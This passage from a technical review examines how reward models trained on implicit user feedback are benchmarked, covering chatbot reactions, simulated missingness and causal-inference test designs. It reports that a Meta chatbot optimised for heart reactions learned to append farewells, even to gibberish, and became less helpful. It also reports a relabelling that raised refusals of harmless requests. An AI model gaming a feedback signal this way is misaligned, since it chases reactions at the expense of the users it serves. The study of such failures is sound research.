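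Another variant exposes a problem with the naive baseline. Wang and colleagues set the probability of the positive and passive group to zero and rescaled the others. Every uncopied answer then has $w = 0$, so the preference loss equals the naive loss, and the two models should differ only through tuning and chance. But this variant scored 0.244, 0.446 and 0.685 on the three datasets, while the naive model scored 0.118, 0.146 and 0.554. The paper's text and table label the two ablated variants differently, but both variants score well above the naive model on every dataset. Differences in tuning or random starts may therefore change $R^2$ by 0.1 or more, which is larger than ImplicitRM's lead over its best rival.

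Wang and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ at every value, and its lead over the naive model on UltraFeedback shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10. This is useful evidence about how the methods perform when copies are scarce, but every point in the sweep is SCAR because $\alpha$ changes the rate for all liked answers together. A test of uneven propensities would hold the overall rate at, say, 30% while changing the rates for factual answers and chat from 30% each to 50% and 10%, and then to 59% and 1%.

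### Safety tests with the same simulated users

Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on the simulated PKU-SafeRLHF copies to train two chatbots. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 83.8% of responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were safe with the naive reward model, 90.6% with the best competing method and 92.6% with ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM also scored highest on two other safety benchmarks and with the second chatbot.

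These tests go further than $R^2$ because they measure what the trained chatbot does. But they use the same constant propensity, which makes the result hard to attribute to debiasing. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and, in its standard form, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its spread, so multiplying all the rewards by $\alpha$ has no effect. A perfectly trained naive reward model would therefore train the same chatbot as a perfectly corrected one. The observed gap must come from how well the particular networks learned, which the ablation suggests may vary considerably.

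The simulated users also have unusual preferences, since they copy only the answers the dataset rates as less harmful. The judge, another language model, counts any refusal of a harmful request as safe, and none of the reported scores measures whether the chatbot also refuses harmless requests.

### "Love" reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on these "love" reactions, which appear on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. If only satisfied users send hearts, the equivalent of $\alpha$ is 0.001 divided by the share of messages that users liked:

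| Share of messages that users liked | Implied $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.00125 |
| 50% | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.01 |

The lowest value in the ImplicitRM experiments was 0.1, which would match Meta's rate only if users liked 1% of messages. If users liked half the messages, a million messages would contain 1,000 hearts and 499,000 liked messages without one, a value of 0.002. Copies may well be more common than hearts, so values for other signals could be higher.

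Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples and raised the share of hearts in it to 10%. Their model, P[Love], predicts whether a message will get a heart. It does not try to separate liking from reacting, so it is a naive model in the terms used here.

The reward model predicts heart reactions well. In held-out conversations, it scored a message with a heart above one without in 85% of comparisons. Across ten versions of the chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts and the change in the rate of heart reactions among live users. With only ten versions, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong evidence that Meta can predict reaction rates before a release.

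They then trained chatbots to raise the score and assigned users at random to three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on P[Love] | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

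The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The significance test treats every prompt as independent, but one user may send many, so the moderate version's smaller gain ($p = 0.034$) is less certain than the p-value alone would indicate.

The high-weight version also learned to say goodbye, sometimes at the end of every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

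The live experiment shows that P[Love] predicts hearts and that training on it produces more of them, but not that users were more satisfied. A message can gain hearts because people like it more or because people who already like it are more inclined to react. The farewells suggest that some of the gain came from this greater inclination to react. The fall in the helpfulness score also suggests this, although that score comes from another reward model, trained on annotators' preferences.

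Han and colleagues offer some evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction. Among new users, a ten-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. They controlled for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day, but users who start out enthusiastic may both send more hearts and stay longer. They found that P[Love] did poorly at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and they recommend using it only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

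The ImplicitRM simulator cannot reproduce this failure because it gives every liked answer the same chance of being copied. A chatbot can then get more copies only by writing answers that more people like, and training it on accurate naive scores would mean training it on a constant multiple of satisfaction. At Meta, however, the chatbot's wording could affect the propensity, which is the chance that a liked answer gets positive feedback.

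Han and colleagues also ran a small semi-synthetic test. They took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 or 0 according to whether the annotator had preferred it. A model trained on these separate labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. This result supports their choice of a yes/no classifier, but the test does not cover missingness, because every remaining answer had a correct label.

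### Four biases in social chat

In *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tried several user reactions as training signals for the company's user-created AI characters. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written comments and whether the user would continue the conversation, but concluded that four biases make such models unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning. Each bias conflicts with an assumption in the ImplicitRM simulator.

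| Bias | What the Meta team observed | Simulated assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer | Every liked answer has the same propensity |
| Ending bias | Thumbs-up cluster at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common | The chatbot cannot attract reactions by changing its wording |
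| Uneven ratios | The balance of positive and negative labels differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation | One $\alpha$ applies to every kind of conversation |
| Confounding context | The models rely on the user's mood in earlier turns more than on the quality of the last answer | A reaction depends only on the answer that received it |

The first bias led the thumbs-up model to prefer long answers to clarifying questions, which could make a chatbot guess when it should ask. The third bias is closest to the problem ImplicitRM was designed for, although uneven ratios could also mean that users are happier with some uses than others. The fourth is harder to correct with propensities. If a user sends a thumbs-up because the previous five answers were good, the latest answer may get a positive label even if it was bad. In the ImplicitRM simulator, users copy only answers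 they like.

Nie and colleagues do not publish measurements of the four biases, so the relative importance of each is unclear. They do report that their twelfth version failed in a live test. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers above the comparison model's in 70.7% of cases, but engagement fell, so they aimed to keep this win rate below 65% in later versions. They also did not reward the chatbot directly for predicted reactions, and used the thumbs-up and continuation models only to help select training examples. Engagement is not the same as satisfaction, but the live test showed that the reward model's scores had stopped tracking the outcome the company wanted.

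Some drift in a chatbot's style may have causes other than the feedback. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The chatbot's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it imitated earlier turns in the conversation. An increase in affectionate language is therefore not enough to prove that the reward model prefers it.

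### Feedback in users' next messages

Users also react in words, by thanking the chatbot, correcting it or repeating the request. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. If users liked half the answers, written praise would correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.02. These real conversations also contain the explicit negative feedback that ImplicitRM assumes is missing.

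Researchers still decide what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated a small sample of WildChat by hand and found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages. They count rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, which probably explains much of the difference. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of positive engagement, so the same message can get opposite labels in the two datasets.

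Automatic labelling also adds errors. On fully annotated conversations, the classifier that Liu and colleagues used found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. They used it to select messages for a larger comparison of WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people test chatbots against one another. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. When they read examples, they found that users often praised the chatbot for answering a request it should have refused. The simulated PKU-SafeRLHF users do the reverse and copy only the less harmful answers.

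The link between praise and prompt quality differed between WildChat and LMSYS. On a rubric for clear, demanding requests, the prompts that drew praise had the highest average score in WildChat and the lowest in LMSYS, where many of them came from people trying to break the chatbot's safety rules. A propensity model fitted to one log might therefore fail on the other.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless trained a useful reward model on WildChat. They sorted feedback into levels of satisfaction, discarded the remaining neutral messages, and kept 186,000 examples. They then tested the model on labels from independent benchmarks, which gives stronger evidence about quality than testing it on more of the same feedback.

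| Benchmark | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Range of eight conventional reward models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 84.8% to 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 42.1% to 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 59.2% to 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 60.6% to 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7% to 70.2% |

WildReward did best on correctness and on RM-Bench's hard cases, where style and length can mislead a reward model, but it was near the bottom of the range on RewardBench. Feedback from ten times as many users also gave better results with the same amount of data. These results are encouraging for real feedback, though they may be partly due to the language model that interpreted the messages.

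The result also depends on which user complaints Peng and colleagues accepted. They changed the labels in 572 cases (0.3% of the data) where a user complained about a refusal that their classifier judged correct. With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter version preferred the correct refusal in 90.4% of safety tests, compared with 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was correct, was 72.0% with the changes and 97.0% without them. The new labels reflect what the researchers thought the chatbot should do rather than what those users wanted, so the target was no longer user preference alone.

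Liu and colleagues studied whether users' complaints can improve a chatbot directly. They gave a stronger language model each complaint, asked it to write a better answer, and trained a chatbot on those answers. Using the content of complaints helped on the short questions in MTBench but not on the longer, more complex tasks in WildBench.

Their comparison of individual answers from LMSYS suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding which answer is better. They used a reward model to compare a chatbot's first answer with the revised answer it gave after the user complained. The revised answer won 58% of comparisons when the reward model's input included the complaint, but only 25% when it contained the original request alone. A benchmark whose "true" labels come from judges who see only the request could therefore mark down answers that users asked for.

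## Benchmark designs that reduce the researcher's influence on the result

In most of the benchmarks covered so far, the team that proposed a method also chose the missingness mechanism, the methods to compare it with and the measure of success. Researchers can limit their influence on the result by testing many mechanisms, fitting the simulator to real data, withholding some of a real experiment's data, or giving these choices to different people. Each design leaves different choices open, so none removes the researcher's influence entirely.

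### Sweeping over mechanisms

The cheapest safeguard is to test every method under a range of mechanisms:

1. Before running any method, write down a family of mechanisms. It should include rules that depend on the features, on the true label, on both, and on a variable that the methods cannot see, each at several strengths.
2. Note which mechanisms satisfy each method's assumptions and which break them. Every method should face some that break them.
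3. Adjust the mechanisms so that they all reveal the same share of labels. Otherwise a stronger bias also means less data, as in Saito and colleagues' click simulator.
4. Make each method estimate its propensities from data that a real user would have.
5. Report every method's error under every mechanism, with the average error, the worst error and any changes in rank.

The earlier example with 1,000 user–item pairs shows what a sweep can reveal. Mechanism A depended only on an item's popularity, and mechanism B only on whether the user liked it. Mechanism C depends on both:

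| Pairs | Number | Propensity | Expected in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, liked | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Popular, not liked | 300 | 0.4 | 120 |
| Unpopular, liked | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Unpopular, not liked | 400 | 0.2 | 80 |

Users like 200 of the 400 pairs in the log, so the naive estimate of the liked share is 0.50, while the true share is 0.30. The log contains 56% of the popular pairs and 24% of the unpopular ones. Of the liked pairs in the log, 160 are popular and 40 are unpopular, so weighting by popularity gives 160/0.56 + 40/0.24 = 452 liked pairs, an estimated share of 0.45. Weighting by rating gives 250 liked pairs and 1,000 others, an estimated share of 0.20.

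| Absolute error | A | B | C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Weighted by popularity | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Weighted by rating | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

No method performs best under all three mechanisms. Rating weighting has the lowest average error and the lowest maximum error, but under mechanism A it performs worse than no correction.

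The average also depends on which mechanisms the researcher included in the family. Here, two of the three depend on the rating. If mechanisms like A made up slightly more than half of the family, and the rest were split equally between mechanisms like B and C, popularity weighting would have the lower average. Repeating a mechanism does not change the worst error, but a single implausible mechanism can determine it. Publishing the full table lets readers apply their own weights.

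Rating weighting also has an unfair advantage in this table because it breaks the rule in step 4. Its propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 are the true values under B, which no log contains. Under C, the average propensity is 0.67 for liked pairs and 0.29 for the others. To learn these values, the analyst would need ratings of randomly chosen pairs, but could then estimate the share liked directly from that sample, without weighting. A fair sweep would give the same sample to every method and include the sample's average as a baseline.

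Pawel and colleagues want reviewers to encourage this kind of test by asking authors to explore conditions in which their method is expected to do badly or fail completely. But even a broad sweep cannot show which mechanism resembles the one behind a real log.

### Fitting the simulator to real data

Causal inference researchers have tried to learn the mechanism from real data by training neural networks to generate similar data. In their setting, the missing value is the outcome a person would have had under the other treatment, and the rule that determines who gets treated corresponds to the missingness mechanism.

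Neal, Huang and Raghupathi (2020), in *RealCause*, introduced the generator that Poinsot and colleagues later criticised. It has four steps:

1. Draw people's features from a real dataset, unchanged.
2. Train one network to predict who gets the treatment and two more to predict the outcomes with and without it. All three share a common network that processes the features.
3. Generate a treatment and both outcomes for each person. Show the methods only the outcome under that treatment, but score them against both.
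4. If desired, change how close the treatment probabilities are to 0 or 1, how much the effect differs between people, or how large it is.

The features are real, and the treatment rule and outcomes imitate the data. But researchers who use the generator assume that the features include every common cause of treatment and outcome. The corresponding assumption for missing labels is that they are missing at random (MAR), which researchers cannot confirm from a log.

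Neal and colleagues checked the realism of their generator on eight datasets by testing whether the generated and real data could come from the same distribution. Nearly all the p-values were far above 0.05. The exceptions came from two tests on one version of the LaLonde data, which come from a job-training programme.

To check whether the tests could detect a bad generator, Neal and colleagues repeated them with a simple linear one. On three non-linear datasets with 177 features, at least two of the five tests that used only treatment and outcome rejected it. None of the tests that also included the features rejected it (p-values between 0.37 and 0.90). This is a serious weakness because the treatment rule relates features to treatment, and these tests could not distinguish a good model of that relationship from a poor one.

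A generator can pass all the tests and still get individual effects wrong, as happened on IHDP, the benchmark based on premature infants. The generator's average effect was close to the true value, but its root mean square error for individual infants was 51.5. Neal and colleagues attribute this to the small training sample of 374 infants.

Parikh, Varjao and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Causal Inference Methods*, built a generator called Credence that lets users set the treatment effect and the hidden bias themselves. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be a person's outcomes with and without treatment, $Z$ the treatment they received and $x$ their features. The user supplies two functions:

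$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid x],$$
$$g(x,z) = \mathbb{E}[Y(z) \mid x, Z=z] - \mathbb{E}[Y(z) \mid x, Z=1-z].$$

The function $f$ is the effect for people with features $x$. The function $g$ compares treated and untreated people with the same features, and asks how different their outcomes would be under the same treatment. If it is zero, the features account for all the relevant differences between the two groups. Training then minimises

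$$\text{mismatch with the real data} + \alpha \cdot (\text{distance from } f) + \beta \cdot (\text{distance from } g),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strictly the generator follows the user's choices.

Choosing $g$ is like choosing how far a missingness mechanism departs from MAR, and the right choice cannot be determined from the data. Parikh and colleagues suggest two approaches. The user can hide each recorded feature in turn and use the largest resulting bias as a guide to the size of $g$, which assumes that unrecorded influences are no stronger than recorded ones. Or the user can search a class of functions for the $f$ and $g$ that cause the largest error, and pick the method whose worst error is smallest. This amounts to a sweep judged by worst error, and the user still chooses the class.

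In tests on simulated data, Credence reproduced the true ranking of methods when the user's functions roughly matched the true process. Parikh and colleagues also tested it on the job-training data and on Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment on class sizes. Both datasets have a randomised part, which provides an estimate of the true effect, and an observational part. Parikh and colleagues trained Credence on the observational part with $f$ and $g$ set to zero, then compared its ranking of methods with a ranking based on how far each method's estimate was from the randomised one.

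The two rankings were largely similar for the job-training data. But the methods had similar average errors on both datasets, so the rankings rest on small differences. In Project STAR, the observational estimates differed significantly from the randomised result. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the experiment may not represent other schools. Hidden differences between the schools would explain the gap equally well, but Parikh and colleagues assumed there were none when they set $g$ to zero.

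### Replacing fixed settings with a distribution

In *Improving Generative Methods for Causal Evaluation via Simulation-Based Inference*, Amaranath, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave several generators a stricter test by training a classifier to distinguish generated job-training records from real ones. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the classifier did no better than chance. Its AUC was 1.0 for RealCause, between 0.95 and 0.97 for Credence, and about 0.67 for FrugalFlows, a newer generator.

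An AUC of 1.0 refutes the claim that RealCause's data are statistically indistinguishable from real data, at least for this dataset. It does not prove that RealCause ranks methods wrongly, because the classifier may be detecting differences that don't affect the ranking.

Amaranath and colleagues argue that part of the problem is forcing a generator to use one fixed value, such as a particular average effect, that may not fit the data. They propose SBICE, which works with a distribution of values:

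1. Give each setting a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what the researcher considers plausible before looking at the data.
2. Draw settings from the prior and generate a dataset with each.
3. Keep the settings whose datasets are closest to the real one, then search around them with a stricter limit. The settings that survive approximate the *posterior*, the distribution after taking the data into account.
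4. Test the methods on datasets generated from the posterior, and report the spread of results.

The next table shows how well the classifier recognised the generated data before and after this search. In the first three rows, the "real" data were also simulated.

| Data to imitate | Generator | AUC with prior | AUC with posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | Linear formulas | 0.77 | 0.50 |
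| Simulated, more complex | Formulas of a suitable form | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Simulated, more complex | FrugalFlows | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Job training, randomised | FrugalFlows | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Job training, observational | FrugalFlows | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Project STAR | FrugalFlows | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The search works very well when the generator can imitate the data closely, but it barely helps on the three real datasets. Amaranath and colleagues attribute the small benefit to generators that are not flexible enough or data that contain too little information.

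Hidden confounding occurs when an unrecorded variable affects both treatment and outcome. Amaranath and colleagues prove that different combinations of treatment effect and hidden confounding can produce exactly the same data, so neither a better generator nor more data would be enough to tell these combinations apart. In their tests on real data, they set hidden confounding to zero.

Weak feedback can leave the researcher's prior unchanged. The taste, exposure and reversed worlds produce identical click rates, so a researcher who starts by giving each a probability of one third will still do so after a million clicks. Their probabilities depend only on the prior, but the researcher at least has to state it openly.

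Fitted generators can also favour methods that resemble them. Amaranath and colleagues warn that a method with the same architecture as the generator may recover the generator's hidden outcomes exactly. RealCause takes its separate outcome networks from TARNet, so it may favour TARNet, as the original IHDP formulas did.

Johansson (2024) combines fitted and invented rules in *IncomeSCM* and states which are which. The simulator follows people's incomes over several years, starting from 30,162 US census records. He fitted the relationships between variables in the first year to those records. Because the records cover only one year, he largely wrote the rules for later years himself, and he invented a variable for whether a person is studying. Methods that predicted the observed outcomes about equally well gave very different estimates of how studying affects income, so predicting the visible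 data well is not enough to show that a method can recover the hidden part.

### Subsampling a randomised experiment

All the generators above invent outcomes. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, avoid this by starting from a randomised trial. They estimate the true average effect from the full trial, then discard participants so that treatment appears to depend on a feature:

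1. Choose a feature related to the outcome, such as age, and a rule that turns it into a probability of treatment.
2. Draw a treatment for each participant with this probability.
3. Keep the participants whose draw matches the treatment they really received, and discard the others.
4. Run the methods on the remaining participants and compare their estimates with the effect in the full trial.

The features, the outcomes and the relationship between them are real. The researcher still chooses the feature and the rule that determine which data are missing, and can imitate hidden confounding by withholding that feature from the methods being tested.

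In *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023) found that this procedure is flawed when the two arms of the trial differ in size. Suppose half of a trial's participants are young and half are old, and the trial treated 30% of them. The treatment raises the outcome by 1.5 for the young and 3.5 for the old, so the average effect is 2.5. The researcher's rule assigns a treatment probability of 0.2 to the young and 0.8 to the old.

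Since most participants went untreated, the draws match more often for the young. The procedure keeps 62% of the young (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) but only 38% of the old. The average effect among those who remain is 2.26, so a perfect method would report that value and the benchmark would count it as an error.

Keith and colleagues instead keep a participant with features $x$ and treatment $t$ with probability

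$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{P^*(t \mid x)}{P(t)},$$

where $P(t)$ is the share of the trial that received $t$, $P^*(t \mid x)$ is the probability under the researcher's rule, and $M$ is a constant large enough that the result never exceeds 1. In the example, $M$ is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67.

| | Effect | Kept by the original procedure | Kept by the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 1.5 | 62% | 37.5% |
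| Old | 3.5 | 38% | 37.5% |
| Average effect among those kept | | 2.26 | 2.50 |

The new procedure preserves the mix of ages but produces a smaller sample. In a simulation with the same effects and the same share of treated people, Keith and colleagues gave the analyst the correct formula for the outcome. The average error was 0.222 with the original procedure and 0.009 with the new one. When the arms were equal in size, both procedures worked well.

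Using real outcomes can change how much methods appear to differ. Gentzel and colleagues compared seven methods on 37 datasets, including trials, simulators, and datasets that paired real features with outcomes from a researcher's formula. The methods performed similarly on most of the trials but varied far more on the datasets with invented outcomes, which suggests that invented outcomes exaggerate the differences between methods. Selection in the trials depended on a single feature, which might have made the task too easy, but using two features gave similar results. The bias in some trials may still have been weak, because it also depends on how strongly the feature affects the outcome, which the researcher cannot set.

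Keith and colleagues' demonstration on real data shows how much researchers still choose. They started with an experiment of about 70,000 observations in which a scholarly search engine had randomly swapped the order of two buttons. They kept 4,379 observations, all for papers in physics or medicine, and made selection depend on the field. They then hid the field and gave the methods the words in each paper's title and abstract, which predict the field almost perfectly.

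The researchers tried several selection rules and picked the one where adjusting for the true field most often left an error smaller than the original bias. This sensibly excludes useless datasets, but it also selects a bias that an ideal correction can remove. Without any correction, the average error was 21% of the true effect, and adjusting for the true field reduced it to 12%. Two methods that used decision trees had errors of 13% and 14%. With linear models, two corrections had errors of 146% and 191%, far worse than no correction.

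The same approach would suit weak feedback. Researchers could start with ratings of randomly chosen items and hide some by a rule. Every label would be a real person's opinion, so they would not need factorization to fill in the table. Researchers would still have to invent the rule, and would often have too little data. For example, hiding 95% of the random ratings in Yahoo! R3 would leave only 2,700.

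### Separating the roles

A team that controls the whole experiment can still adjust its choices after seeing the results, as Pawel and colleagues deliberately did with AINET. They list many other ways to favour a method, such as tuning only that method, adding simulation runs until a difference appears, and trying random seeds until the method performs best.

A protocol written in advance makes such changes visible. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, provide a widely used outline called ADEMP, for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. An *estimand* is the quantity that the methods try to estimate. For the 1,000-pair example, a protocol could look like this:

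| Element | Entry | A later change that it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Find which correction works when popularity, liking or both affect what users rate | Presenting the study as a test of item rankings |
| Data-generating mechanisms | A, B and C, with their probabilities | Dropping mechanism A |
| Estimand | The share of all pairs that users like | Reporting popular items only |
| Methods | Naive, popularity weighting and rating weighting, with the source of each one's propensities | Dropping the naive method |
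| Performance measures | Absolute error under each mechanism, average and worst | Reporting only the average |

Morris and colleagues also distinguish studies that show a method can work from studies that try to break it. Both are useful, but readers need to know which kind they are reading. A benchmark that satisfies all of a method's assumptions is the first kind, however many datasets it uses.

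A protocol should also state how many times the researchers will repeat the simulation. The *Monte Carlo standard error* of an average is the standard deviation across repetitions divided by the square root of the number of repetitions. Schnabel and colleagues' experiment had 50 draws and a standard deviation of 0.007, so this error is about 0.001, which is small enough to support their comparison. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* reviewed 321 articles, 100 of which contained simulations, and found that many of those simulation studies did not report this uncertainty, justify the number of repetitions or share their code. It also offers a template for registering ADEMP protocols.

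Pawel and colleagues concede that a researcher can run simulations until the results look good and only then register a protocol. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether protocols improve simulation studies as they seem to improve research in other fields. Dividing the work gives stronger protection, because the people who choose the mechanism then have no favourite method:

1. One group writes the mechanisms and generates the data.
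2. Another group runs the methods without knowing the mechanisms.
3. Whoever analyses the results sees shuffled method names until the analysis is final.
4. The groups publish all the results, with dated records of any change to the plan.

Pawel and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which one group simulated the data and an independent group analysed them. A more common design is the *neutral comparison study*, in which researchers compare only methods they did not invent. Hager and colleagues' rerun on Baidu's click data was close to a neutral comparison study.

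*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) extends the separation to a whole field. It argues that each new paper tends to compare its method with an old one under newly chosen conditions, so the new methods are never compared with each other under the same conditions. It proposes a shared collection of methods, mechanisms and performance measures, in which new entries of each kind are introduced separately. The author of a new method would then have to test it on mechanisms that other people wrote.

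If researchers filled such a collection with existing positive-unlabelled benchmarks, most of the mechanisms would be SCAR, and comparisons by neutral authors would still mostly show which methods work best under SCAR. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* likens simulations to laboratory and animal studies, and tests on many real datasets to trials with patients. By that analogy, better-run simulations don't replace tests on real data, which require someone to collect real labels.

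### What a paper should disclose about its mechanism

Whichever design researchers use, readers need the following information to judge the result:

- **The rule:** the full formula for the propensity, every constant in it, and the order of the steps. In the ImplicitRM paper, whether the data are exactly SCAR depends on that order.
- **The labels:** where they came from, and whether a model similar to the tested methods filled any in.
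- **What each method received:** true propensities, the share of positives, random ratings, or oracle labels for tuning.
- **What the rule produced:** the share of labels revealed in each class and major group, and the smallest propensity.
- **Assumptions:** which ones the rule satisfies and which it breaks, for every method in the comparison.
- **Evidence for the rule:** which features of a real log it matches, and which of its settings no log could determine.
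- **Alternatives:** every other mechanism and strength the researchers tried, including in pilot runs, with the results and the date on which they settled the final choice.
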